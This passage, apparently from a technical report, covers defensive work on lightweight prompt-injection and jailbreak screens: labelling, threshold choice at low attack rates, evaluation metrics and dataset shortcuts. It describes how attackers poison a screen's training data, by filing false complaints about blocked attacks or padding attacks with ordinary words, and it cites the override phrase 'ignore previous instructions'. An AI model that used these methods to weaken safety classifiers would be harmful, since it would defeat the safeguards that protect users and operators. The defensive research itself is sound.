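User reports are free but incomplete. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report in *The War Against Spam* that many Gmail users seldom or never reported spam, and hardly any looked through the spam folder for legitimate mail. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, a carelessly designed training program could label most of it as legitimate. Cormack and Kołcz found in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from user feedback had higher error rates than the best filters.

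Reports are likely to be even scarcer for prompts, because someone who writes a jailbreak has no reason to report it and the victim of an indirect prompt injection may never learn of it. Users are more likely to complain that the screen blocked a harmless request, but an attacker can make the same complaint about a blocked attack.

A guard model can label far more prompts than people can, but a screen trained on its verdicts will also learn its mistakes. Developers can have people check the difficult cases. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar process for OpenAI's content-moderation classifiers, in which GPT-4 helped label training data and people then reviewed it.

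Labeling only the prompts that the screen flags biases the training data, whoever assigns the labels. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) deals with classifiers trained on such labels. Reviewers can correct false alarms, which are among the flagged prompts, but missed attacks never enter the counts. If a new template gets past the screen, its phrases keep the same ratios however often attackers use it.

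Adding every passed prompt to the harmless class is worse. If 20 missed attacks share a phrase that the labelled attacks never use, the phrase gets a count of 20 in the harmless class and 0 in the attack class. With equal totals, its ratio is 1/21, so the screen treats the phrase as strong evidence that a prompt is safe.

The remedy is to label a random sample of the passed prompts. If a screen passes 10,000 prompts in a week and 20 of them are attacks, a sample of 1,000 will contain two attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of containing none. Finding those two examples takes a lot of reading, but the sample also gives an unbiased estimate of how many attacks are getting through, which the flagged prompts cannot provide.

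Selecting which prompts to label, rather than sampling them at random, finds more attacks for the same effort. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes a moderation classifier from OpenAI, 3.4% of randomly sampled texts were undesired, compared with about 40% of those an active-learning method selected. For a prompt screen, good candidates include prompts that score just below the threshold and prompts with many unknown words. The random sample is still necessary, because a method that relies on the screen's scores can miss the attacks to which the screen gives the lowest scores. A guard model could classify the sample first, and people could then check its uncertain classifications.

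### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means tampering with the examples that a classifier learns from. An attacker can get attacks into the harmless class, for instance by falsely complaining that they were wrongly blocked, which makes hostile words look harmless. An attacker can also fill obvious attacks with ordinary words. Reviewers will correctly label those prompts as attacks, so the ordinary words will be added to the attack counts and start to look hostile. Poisoning changes the scores of other people's prompts, whereas adding harmless words to a single prompt changes only that prompt's score.

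Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested the second kind of poisoning on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They trained the filter on 10,000 e-mails, half of them spam, and added messages labelled as spam that contained tens of thousands of words. When the added messages used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups and made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

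The poisoned messages made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. SpamBayes scores a word by how many messages of each class contain it, so making a message longer does not weaken its effect on each word's score.

Multinomial naive Bayes would respond differently, because it divides each count by the total number of tokens in the class. If prompts in the worked example average 20 tokens, there are about 1,000 of them. Ten poisoned attacks, each containing all 5,000 vocabulary words once, would raise the ratio of a previously unseen word from 1 to 2.5, but lower that of "ignore" from 10 to 2.5 and that of "the" from 1 to 0.24. The screen would then miss real attacks as well as give rare words the wrong weight. Limiting how many tokens one prompt can add to the counts would prevent most of this.

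Nelson and colleagues also tried to make the filter block particular messages by training it on spam that contained words the attacker expected those messages to use. They added 300 such spam messages to 5,000 training e-mails. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 targets. A similar attack on a prompt screen could block questions about one product or subject while leaving the overall false-positive rate almost unchanged.

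Later evidence on prompt filters concerns neural guard models. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of a guard model's retraining data could make it wrongly flag up to 100% of targeted kinds of harmless prompts and miss up to 96% of harmful ones.

### Checking examples before they count

Nelson and colleagues' main defence was to measure each message's effect on the filter before accepting it for training. They trained SpamBayes on 20 messages with and without the new one, tested both versions on 50 others, and repeated this five times with different samples. They rejected the new message if it caused many more errors. This test caught every dictionary-style attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

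The test failed against the attack on particular messages because that attack affected future mail that was not in the test sample. For a prompt screen, the test set should therefore include harmless prompts on every subject that matters to the application. The test takes little compute with Naive Bayes, since the program only has to add the candidate's counts, score the test prompts and subtract the counts again. The training samples must be small, as they were here, because one prompt among 10,000 may have no visible effect.

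They also tried resetting the thresholds after an attack. The filter then stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure". In a system with a guard model, this reset would protect harmless prompts but send nearly every attack to the guard model, which costs more to run.

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses. He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and releasing the new one only if it correctly classifies a fixed, hand-checked set of examples.

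These checks slow down retraining, but the delay is justified because five examples can raise a phrase's ratio from 1 to 6. A developer could add new examples from trusted reviewers immediately and hold back those from user reports until someone has checked a sample. Keeping a separate table of counts for each source and week also helps. If a source later proves to be poisoned, the program can subtract its tables from the totals and recalculate the weights from the remaining counts.

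## Setting the threshold when attacks are rare

A developer has to decide how high a prompt's score must be before the system acts on it. With a higher threshold, the screen flags fewer harmless prompts but misses more attacks. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how rare attacks are.

### The cost of each error

Suppose a prompt has probability *p* of being an attack. Passing it costs, on average, *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

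*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of an attack. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any prompt whose odds are above 1 to 20, or a probability of about 4.8%. Sahami and colleagues' spam filter used a threshold of 99.9%, which makes sense if losing a real message is 999 times as bad as reading a junk one.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general rule that allows correct decisions to have costs too. Each cost in the ratio is then the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one for the same kind of prompt. Elkan warns that people easily measure costs from inconsistent baselines. With a screen, someone might enter the damage from an attack both as the cost of a miss and as the benefit of a catch, which counts it twice.

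The harm from an error can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. An attack on an agent that can send e-mail may do far more damage than an attack on a recipe assistant, so a company that runs both may need a different threshold for each. The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Blocking a harmless prompt deprives a user of an answer, while sending it to a guard model uses some computation, so some designs set a low threshold for sending prompts to the guard model and a high one for blocking them.

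### A million prompts a day

Suppose an application receives one million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter has a recall of 90%. The table shows what the filter flags at different false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
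| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, more than 98 of every 100 alarms are false. Better recall hardly helps, since a filter that caught all 1,000 attacks at that rate would still have a precision of only 2.0%. The reason is clear when precision is written as odds:

odds that a flagged prompt is an attack = (attacks / harmless prompts) × (recall / false-positive rate)

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, recall has to be 999 times the false-positive rate for half of the alarms to be real. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the false-positive rate has to be about 0.1% or lower.

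Accuracy doesn't help choose between these filters, because a filter that never flags anything classifies about 99.9% of the prompts correctly, while the filter in the first row classifies about 95% correctly.

The argument comes from research on detecting intrusions into computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day, including two intrusions of ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit a detector's usefulness.

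He was concerned about the security officer who has to investigate each alarm. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings are false, although nobody had run such experiments in computer security. A filter that blocks prompts automatically has no operator, but every false alarm blocks a user's harmless prompt.

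The base rate of 0.1% used here is an assumption, as were the figures in Axelsson's example. The real share of attacks varies between applications and may jump during a campaign. If it rose to 1%, a filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of about 90% instead of 47%.

### Correcting the prior

Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. A naive Bayes classifier that takes its prior from such a training set starts with a probability of about 50% that any prompt is an attack. In the worked example with "ignore", "previous" and "instructions", this prior produced odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of an attack, or a probability of 99.9%. If only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the same word counts give odds of 1,000 to 999, or a probability of about 50%.

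The general correction is

corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds of an attack in traffic / odds of an attack in the training set)

With a balanced training set and a base rate of 0.1%, this means subtracting 6.91, the logarithm of 999, from every naive Bayes score.

Elkan proved an equivalent formula for probabilities, which applies to any classifier whose probabilities are correct for the training mix. Logistic regression needs the same correction because its constant term depends on the share of attacks in the training set. Akinrele and Gowda trained on 504 attacks and 190 harmless prompts. Logistic regression trained on that mix without class reweighting would need its odds divided by about 2,650 to suit traffic with one attack in 1,000 prompts.

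The formula assumes that only the share of attacks changes, while the attacks and the harmless prompts themselves stay the same. This assumption is unlikely to hold fully for a prompt screen, because public training data rarely resembles an application's own traffic.

Combining the correction with the rule for weighing the two errors gives a threshold for the whole prompt's likelihood ratio. If both errors are equally bad, the screen should flag a prompt only when its words are at least 999 times as probable in attacks as in harmless prompts. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio of 50 is enough.

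A developer might try to get the same effect by adding harmless prompts to the training set until attacks are as rare there as in the traffic. Elkan sees little reason to expect this to improve a Bayesian classifier, because changing the mix alters only the prior, though with add-one smoothing it also shifts the ratios of rare words, as an earlier example showed. Adding new kinds of harmless prompts is still valuable because it improves the word counts.

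Even after the correction, naive Bayes probabilities tend to be too extreme. Elkan therefore recommends finding the threshold by experiment, relying on the classifier's tendency to rank examples correctly. A threshold chosen that way needs no correction to the prior.

### Why F1 and area under the curve say little here

Most published results come from test sets with a far higher share of attacks than real traffic. Fomin (2026), for instance, compiled a benchmark of 105,000 samples for *When Benchmarks Lie*, and 47% of them are malicious. F1 for the attack class depends on precision, so it changes with the share of attacks. The table compares two filters with 90% recall, first on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, then on the traffic in the example.

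| False-positive rate | F1, balanced test set | F1, one attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.62 |

On the balanced set the filters look almost equally good, yet in use one produces 50 times as many false alarms as the other.

The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the base rate, but it mostly measures performance at false-positive rates too high for a filter to use. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The part of the curve below a 1% false-positive rate, where a filter has to operate, contributes at most 0.01 to the total, so a detector could catch no attacks in that range and still have an AUC of 0.99.

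Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate directly measures the relevant part of the ROC curve. Akinrele and Gowda report both this recall and AUC for logistic regression on TF-IDF weights. On their test set with hard-benign prompts (harmless ones that resemble attacks), AUC was 0.92, but the classifier caught only 23% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. On a larger set of ordinary prompt injections, AUC was 0.74 and recall at the same false-positive rate was 3.8%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, precision at these recall levels would be about 2% and 0.4%, respectively.

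The choice of measure can also change which model ranks higher. On the hard-benign set, the TF-IDF classifier had the highest macro-F1 and a higher AUC than DeBERTa, a fine-tuned neural model (0.92 against 0.88). But at a false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the TF-IDF classifier caught 23%. DeBERTa's lead is uncertain because its detection rate varied widely across the three training splits, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

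Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that evaluation should test the quality of a classifier's probabilities across many thresholds and base rates. They favour measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The Brier score would suit a developer who doesn't yet know the costs of each kind of error, but naive Bayes would score badly on it without recalibration, even where it ranked prompts well. Reporting recall at several low false-positive rates is a practical compromise.

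### PromptShield

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark and a detector designed for low false-positive rates. The benchmark's harmless examples include ordinary chatbot questions and requests in which an application combines its own instructions with outside data. Its attacks are prompt injections, most made by adding a hostile instruction to a harmless request. The training and test sets draw on different source data sets and use different stock phrases to introduce the injected instruction, so a detector can't succeed just by memorising those phrases.

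They fine-tuned several neural models on up to 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks, and tested them on about 24,000 others. For each detector, including existing ones, they then looked for thresholds that gave false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%. The table shows part of the results.

| Detector | Parameters | AUC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta, first version) | 279 million | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
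| InjecGuard | 184 million | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-small | 61 million | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-large | 751 million | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

AUC was a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates. The smallest PromptShield model had a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but caught about a third as many attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rankings can also change between 1% and 0.1%. InjecGuard caught more attacks than Prompt Guard at 1% but fewer at 0.1%.

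Default thresholds did badly too. At its standard setting of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% required a threshold of 0.99988. At that rate, it caught 12.8% of attacks here, compared with the 71% Meta had reported on its own test data.

If the largest model screened a million prompts a day, including 1,000 attacks, a stricter threshold that cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would avoid 8,991 false alarms but miss about 295 more attacks. The stricter threshold is therefore better only if a missed attack does less harm than about 30 false alarms.

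None of these detectors is a word-count classifier, so the figures don't show how well naive Bayes would do. The smallest neural model's weak results are not encouraging, and the stock phrases changed between training and testing, which would probably hurt a word-count classifier more than a large language model. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds on the test data and should have used a separate validation set. Their recall figures therefore apply only if a developer already knows the right threshold for the traffic.

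### Choosing the threshold on real traffic

A threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% on one kind of text may give a different rate on another. When Jacob and colleagues set their largest model's threshold to give 0.1% on application requests, it flagged 0.18% of chatbot questions. A version trained without chatbot questions flagged 0.38%. *PIShield* (2025) found extremely high false-positive rates for several detectors on data sets of long documents. The sample used to set the threshold should therefore come from the application itself, in the form the screen will receive, and should contain no prompts from the training set.

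Suppose the developer draws 10,000 prompts at random and wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The program scores them all and sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten prompts above it.

Reviewers first have to remove the attacks from the sample. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 prompts contain about ten attacks, which is also the number of false alarms the target allows. If those ten have the highest scores and stay in the sample, the threshold ends up above nearly every harmless prompt, and the screen misses attacks that a lower threshold would catch. Reviewers only need to read the few hundred highest-scoring prompts, because lower-scoring ones don't affect the threshold. If they also remove harmless prompts that merely mention attacks, the measured false-positive rate will be too low.

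Ranking prompts by their naive Bayes log scores works better than ranking them by probability, because very high probabilities can round to the same value. Seventeen words that are each 10 times as likely in attacks as in harmless prompts give odds of 10¹⁷ to 1, which standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds to a probability of exactly 1. If too many harmless prompts share that value, no threshold can separate them. One of the PromptShield models may have had this problem, since no usable threshold gave it a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

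With the threshold fixed, the developer can measure recall on attacks kept out of training. The recall estimate is usually less reliable than the false-positive rate, because most of the attacks must come from public collections rather than the application's own traffic. The developer should repeat the whole procedure after each retraining, since new word counts change the scores.

### How many harmless prompts it takes

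A false-positive rate of 0.1% means an average of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts, so a small sample gives only a very rough estimate of it. A filter with that rate has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms in a sample of 1,000. The table gives the range of true rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Harmless prompts in the sample | False alarms | 95% confidence interval for the rate |
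|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

About 3,000 harmless prompts are enough to show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, but only if the filter flags none of them. About 10,000 are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of two. These numbers assume that the prompts are independent, so a hundred near-identical requests from one customer shouldn't count as a hundred prompts. The developer should also measure the rate on a fresh sample, because the threshold was chosen to make the rate on the original sample match the target.

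Many published test sets are too small to measure low false-alarm rates. One of Akinrele and Gowda's sets contains only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 2.5%. Their hard-benign set has 339 prompts. Even in the PromptShield test, a rate of 0.05% means fewer than 12 false alarms.

Labelling 100,000 prompts by hand is rarely practical, but a developer can avoid most of that work by running the screen on live traffic without letting it block anything. When attacks are rare, nearly all the traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of prompts that the screen flags. In the example with a 0.1% false-positive rate, the screen flags 1,899 of a million prompts, which shows that the rate is at most about 0.19%. If reviewers then read a random 200 of the flagged prompts and find that 47% are attacks, the estimated number of false alarms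 is about 1,000, give or take 130. The false-positive rate is then between roughly 0.09% and 0.11%, about as precise as the result from 100,000 labelled prompts.

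## Test scores, and how data sets inflate them

Naive Bayes has reached 99% accuracy at telling adversarial prompts from harmless texts. That figure depends heavily on which attacks and harmless texts the testers collected, and a classifier can score that high without learning much about attacks.

### A 99% score

In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025), Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues tested multinomial naive Bayes on the TF-IDF weights of 1,000 terms. Their attacks came from HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which players tried to make a model ignore its instructions and output a set phrase. The researchers labelled every submission they kept as an attack, whether or not it had worked. Their harmless texts were single sentences from the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD 2.0, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. They trained the classifier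 on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest, 20,043 attacks and 20,043 harmless sentences.

| Classifier | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 201 | 100 | 99.0% | 0.50% |
| Random forest | 72 | 115 | 99.6% | 0.57% |
| LSTM | 102 | 28 | 99.5% | 0.14% |

Naive Bayes made about twice as many errors as the LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order, but all three classifiers were right more than 99% of the time. If one in every 1,000 prompts were an attack, five out of six alarms from naive Bayes would still be false.

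The paper calls for some caution because its claims don't all match its own results. It names the random forest as the best classifier, though the LSTM made fewer errors. It reports 77% accuracy for a simpler neural network, but that network's error counts imply 93%.

The larger problem is that the attacks are commands to a chatbot while the harmless texts are statements from an encyclopedia, so a classifier can get nearly everything right by telling commands from descriptions. Shaheer and colleagues list "please", "ignore", "translate", "respond", "say" and "instructions" among the most frequent words in the attacks. Only "ignore" and perhaps "instructions" have much to do with overriding anything. "Please translate this recipe" contains two of the six words, and the training set has no ordinary requests from which a classifier could learn that these words are usually harmless.

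Suppose, for example, that "please" occurs 99 times in 10,000 tokens of attacks and never in 10,000 tokens of encyclopedia text. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words and add-one smoothing, its likelihood ratio is 100. Now add to the harmless class 10,000 tokens of ordinary requests, in which "please" also occurs 99 times. The ratio falls to (100 / 15,000) / (100 / 25,000), or about 1.7, so the word now has little value as evidence of an attack, even though the attacks haven't changed.

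Shaheer and colleagues removed one giveaway by replacing "PWNED", a word in the competition's target phrase, with random strings of four to eight characters. But this may have let copies of the same attack into both the training set and the test set. Players often sent one text to several models, as sample rows in the paper show. If the researchers inserted the random strings before removing duplicates, identical attacks would have become different texts and stayed in the data. The random strings would hardly ever be among the 1,000 terms, so the copies would still have nearly identical features.

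The cleaning also made the test easier. It removed non-English characters and left out the competition's hardest levels, where most submissions were unintelligible. Word counts work worst on disguised text, so the test probably excluded many of the attacks that naive Bayes would have missed.

Shaheer and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks cover only about eight types, one for each level of the competition they used, and that their setting is a single-purpose application rather than a chatbot. Their choice of harmless text makes more sense in an application that should receive only passages to summarise, because any command there is somewhat suspicious. But some harmless passages, such as recipes and user manuals, consist largely of commands.

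### Naive Bayes on neural features

Two other tests used naive Bayes on features from neural networks instead of word counts. In *Security of Large Language Models (LLM)*, the GitHub user sinanw (2023) compared classifiers on a collection of normal prompts and prompt injections from the software company deepset, mostly in English, with some in German and other languages. A multilingual version of BERT turned each prompt into an embedding, and Gaussian naive Bayes used the numbers in the embedding as features.

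The test set has 116 prompts. The published percentages imply that 60 were attacks and 56 were harmless, which gives these error counts:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 88.8% | 5 | 8 |
| Random forest | 89.7% | 12 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 95.7% | 5 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | 4 | 0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 97.4% | 3 | 0 |

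The first four classifiers used the same embeddings. Naive Bayes missed only one more attack than logistic regression, and the rest of the gap comes from its eight false alarms. Overcounting is a likely reason, because the numbers in an embedding carry overlapping information.

The test is too small to show much more. Logistic regression flagged none of the 56 harmless prompts, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 5%. Its accuracy differs from the fine-tuned neural model's by one prompt.

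Naive Bayes did better with fewer features. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise by talking to a simulated patient. Six people rated each student message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-type language models to predict the average ratings. Gaussian naive Bayes used only these four predicted ratings as features.

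The test set contained 281 messages from 11 conversations, and none of the training messages came from those conversations. Naive Bayes classified 252 messages correctly (89.7%), a random forest 253 and logistic regression 250. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 78%. Naive Bayes missed 10 of the 61 jailbreaks and flagged 19 of the 220 harmless messages.

The features left the most room for improvement. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the predicted ratings with human ones, naive Bayes's errors fell from 29 to 17. Other mistakes came from things the four ratings don't measure. At least four of the seven classifiers they tried let through an instruction to listen to a patient's forehead, which is polite and sounds medical but makes no clinical sense. The annotators had labelled it a jailbreak because Nguyen and colleagues used that word for any message that pushed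 the simulation off course. This definition is much broader than the usual one, so the scores are hard to compare with those from other jailbreak tests.

These results suggest that the independence assumption does little harm when the classifier uses a few well-chosen features. But this design runs four fine-tuned neural networks on every message, so it is no longer a lightweight screen.

### Data-set shortcuts

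A data-set shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label only because it reveals which collection a text came from. "Please" works this way in the competition data, since it appears in prompts to chatbots but rarely in Wikipedia.

Fomin measured how much a score can fall when such shortcuts stop working. The benchmark pools 18 public data sets, which become 17 after two that share a format are merged. Six of the 17 contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so for 11 of them, recognising the source is enough to know the label. The harmless sources include business e-mails from the Enron corporation. One of the all-attack sources, Mosscap, consists of attempts to extract a secret password, and all 10,114 of its samples begin with the same system prompt.

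The classifier was logistic regression on activations (the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text) rather than word counts. The main experiments took the activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at the end of the user's message.

Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled samples at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. The area under the curve was 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-data-set-out testing, which trains on all the data sets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every data set. The area under the curve for all the predictions together was 0.912.

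A randomly chosen harmless text outscored a randomly chosen attack about 4 times in 1,000 under cross-validation and 88 times in 1,000 when the data set was new. Activations from three other language models gave drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The loss varied widely between data sets. For the six that came with their own test sets, the table shows the classifier's accuracy with and without training on other samples from the same data set.

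| Data set | Trained on the same data set | Data set held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attacks only) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless only) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples, so the differences between them are approximate. The deepset row uses the same 116 test prompts as the GitHub project, where logistic regression classified 96.6% correctly. The project trained that classifier only on deepset's prompts, while about one in 200 of Fomin's training samples came from deepset. The features differed too, but part of the higher score probably came from fitting one small data set closely.

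Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five data sets that contain reasonable shares of both classes, so the separation of classes by source doesn't explain the whole drop. Attacks within one collection often share a format, a language or a few authors, and so do its harmless prompts.

Fomin also looked for the shortcuts directly. A classifier trained to identify a sample's source instead of its label was right 89% of the time on the same activations and 97% of the time on a sparse version of them. To make the sparse version, another network rewrites the activations as a long list of mostly zeros, in which each entry, or feature, is meant to stand for one concept. Of the 50 sparse features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight when some single data set was left out.

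Deleting those 14 features changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the drop. Seven standard remedies, such as giving each data set equal influence or training the classifier to hide a sample's source, raised accuracy on held-out data sets by at most 0.7 points.

### The same error in word counts

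A word-count classifier can make the same error, because collections differ in vocabulary at least as obviously as in their effect on a language model. E-mails, for example, contain "subject" and "forwarded". If Mosscap's shared system prompt were part of the text, every word in it, including the made-up password "LIGHTHOUSE", would occur more than 10,000 times among the attacks. A naive Bayes classifier would treat "lighthouse" as one of the best signs of an attack, and the word would also predict attacks in cross-validation.

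Fomin's measure of a shortcut is easy to apply to naive Bayes. It is the smallest share of a feature's weight that remains when one data set is removed:

retention(*w*) = the lowest value, over all data sets, of (weight of *w* without the data set / weight of *w* with all of them)

Suppose again that each class has 10,000 tokens and the vocabulary has 5,000 words. "Subject" occurs 9 times in attacks and 99 times in harmless texts, but 90 of those 99 uses come from one 2,000-token collection of e-mails. "Ignore" occurs 99 times in attacks and 9 times in harmless texts, and its uses in attacks are spread evenly over ten collections of 1,000 tokens each. Removing one of those ten collections removes about 10 uses of "ignore", which is the figure used in the table.

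| Word | Data set removed | Ratio before | Ratio after | Share of weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject | The e-mails | 0.10 | 0.87 | 6% |
| ignore | One collection of attacks | 10 | 9.6 | 98% |

The word "subject" looked like strong evidence that a text was harmless, but nearly all of that evidence came from a single source. This error makes the classifier more likely to miss an instruction that an attacker hides in an e-mail. A thread with four message headers contains "subject" four times, and each occurrence divides the classifier's estimated odds of an attack by 10.

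The program only has to subtract one data set's counts at a time, and each subtraction also produces the classifier for a leave-one-data-set-out test. A developer can then review the high-weight words with low retention and drop those that only describe a source. Fomin's experiment with the 14 features suggests that dropping them will improve the explanations more than the scores, because many weaker words from the same source remain.

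Some data sets are so similar that leaving only one of them out of training is too easy a test. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain direct requests for harmful content. Fomin's classifier caught 71% of their prompts when they were left out one at a time, but 45% when both were left out. The right group to hold out may also be smaller than a data set, such as a whole conversation, as in Nguyen and colleagues' test, or every copy of a template when jailbreaks are copied from a website.

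It also helps to collect attacks and harmless texts from the same places. For a screen that checks incoming e-mail, a developer can insert injections into some of the application's own messages and leave others clean, so that "subject" occurs equally often in both classes. The loss on Fomin's mixed data sets shows that this doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Even a small drop on held-out data sets doesn't show that the screen would withstand an attacker who adapts to it, since the texts in such a test were written without the screen in mind.

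### Word counts against neural models

Akinrele and Gowda tested logistic regression on TF-IDF weights in this way, alongside neural models that had the same training data. The 694 training prompts came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench (which has both harmful and harmless requests) and the deepset collection. One test set came from the same three sources, and three others came from sources that played no part in training:

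- HarmBench for the attacks and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, for the harmless prompts: 768 prompts.
- A collection of prompt injections and NotInject, whose harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks: 678 prompts.
- Qualifire, a benchmark with both prompt injections and harmless prompts: 3,986 prompts.

The table gives the average macro-F1 over three training splits. The embedding model is logistic regression on sentence embeddings, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa are neural models fine-tuned on the training prompts.

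| Test set | TF-IDF | Embeddings | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Injections and NotInject | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Qualifire | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

RoBERTa scored highest on familiar sources, but its score fell by about 0.2 on HarmBench and Alpaca and by about 0.3 on both Qualifire and the injections paired with NotInject. The TF-IDF classifier was by far the weakest on familiar sources and on HarmBench, but it scored highest on the injections paired with NotInject and beat both fine-tuned models on Qualifire.

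Its low score on familiar sources is partly due to the threshold. The area under the curve there was 0.90, so the classifier ranked the prompts much better than a macro-F1 of 0.60 suggests. Akinrele and Gowda chose each model's threshold on a validation set with only 41 harmless prompts, so the choice depended a lot on chance.

Thresholds had the opposite effect on the Qualifire result. At a false-positive rate of 5%, RoBERTa caught 31% of the attacks, DeBERTa 29% and the TF-IDF classifier 15%. The neural models were better at ranking attacks above harmless prompts, but their thresholds, chosen on the validation set, suited the new prompts badly.

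The TF-IDF classifier's lead over DeBERTa on the injections and NotInject is more convincing, but it also depends on the false-positive rate. At a rate of 10%, TF-IDF caught 75% of the attacks and DeBERTa caught 64%. At 5%, DeBERTa led by 60% to 54%. DeBERTa's results varied so much between the three training splits that neither difference is reliable.

Akinrele and Gowda attribute the TF-IDF classifier's success on this set to the explicit override vocabulary in many of the attacks. They regard this as a pattern in this data set and don't expect it to carry over to others. The set also takes all its attacks from one collection and all its harmless prompts from another, so some of the classifier's ability to separate them may come from differences in style between the collections. The TF-IDF classifier did less well on Qualifire, which has both classes in one benchmark.

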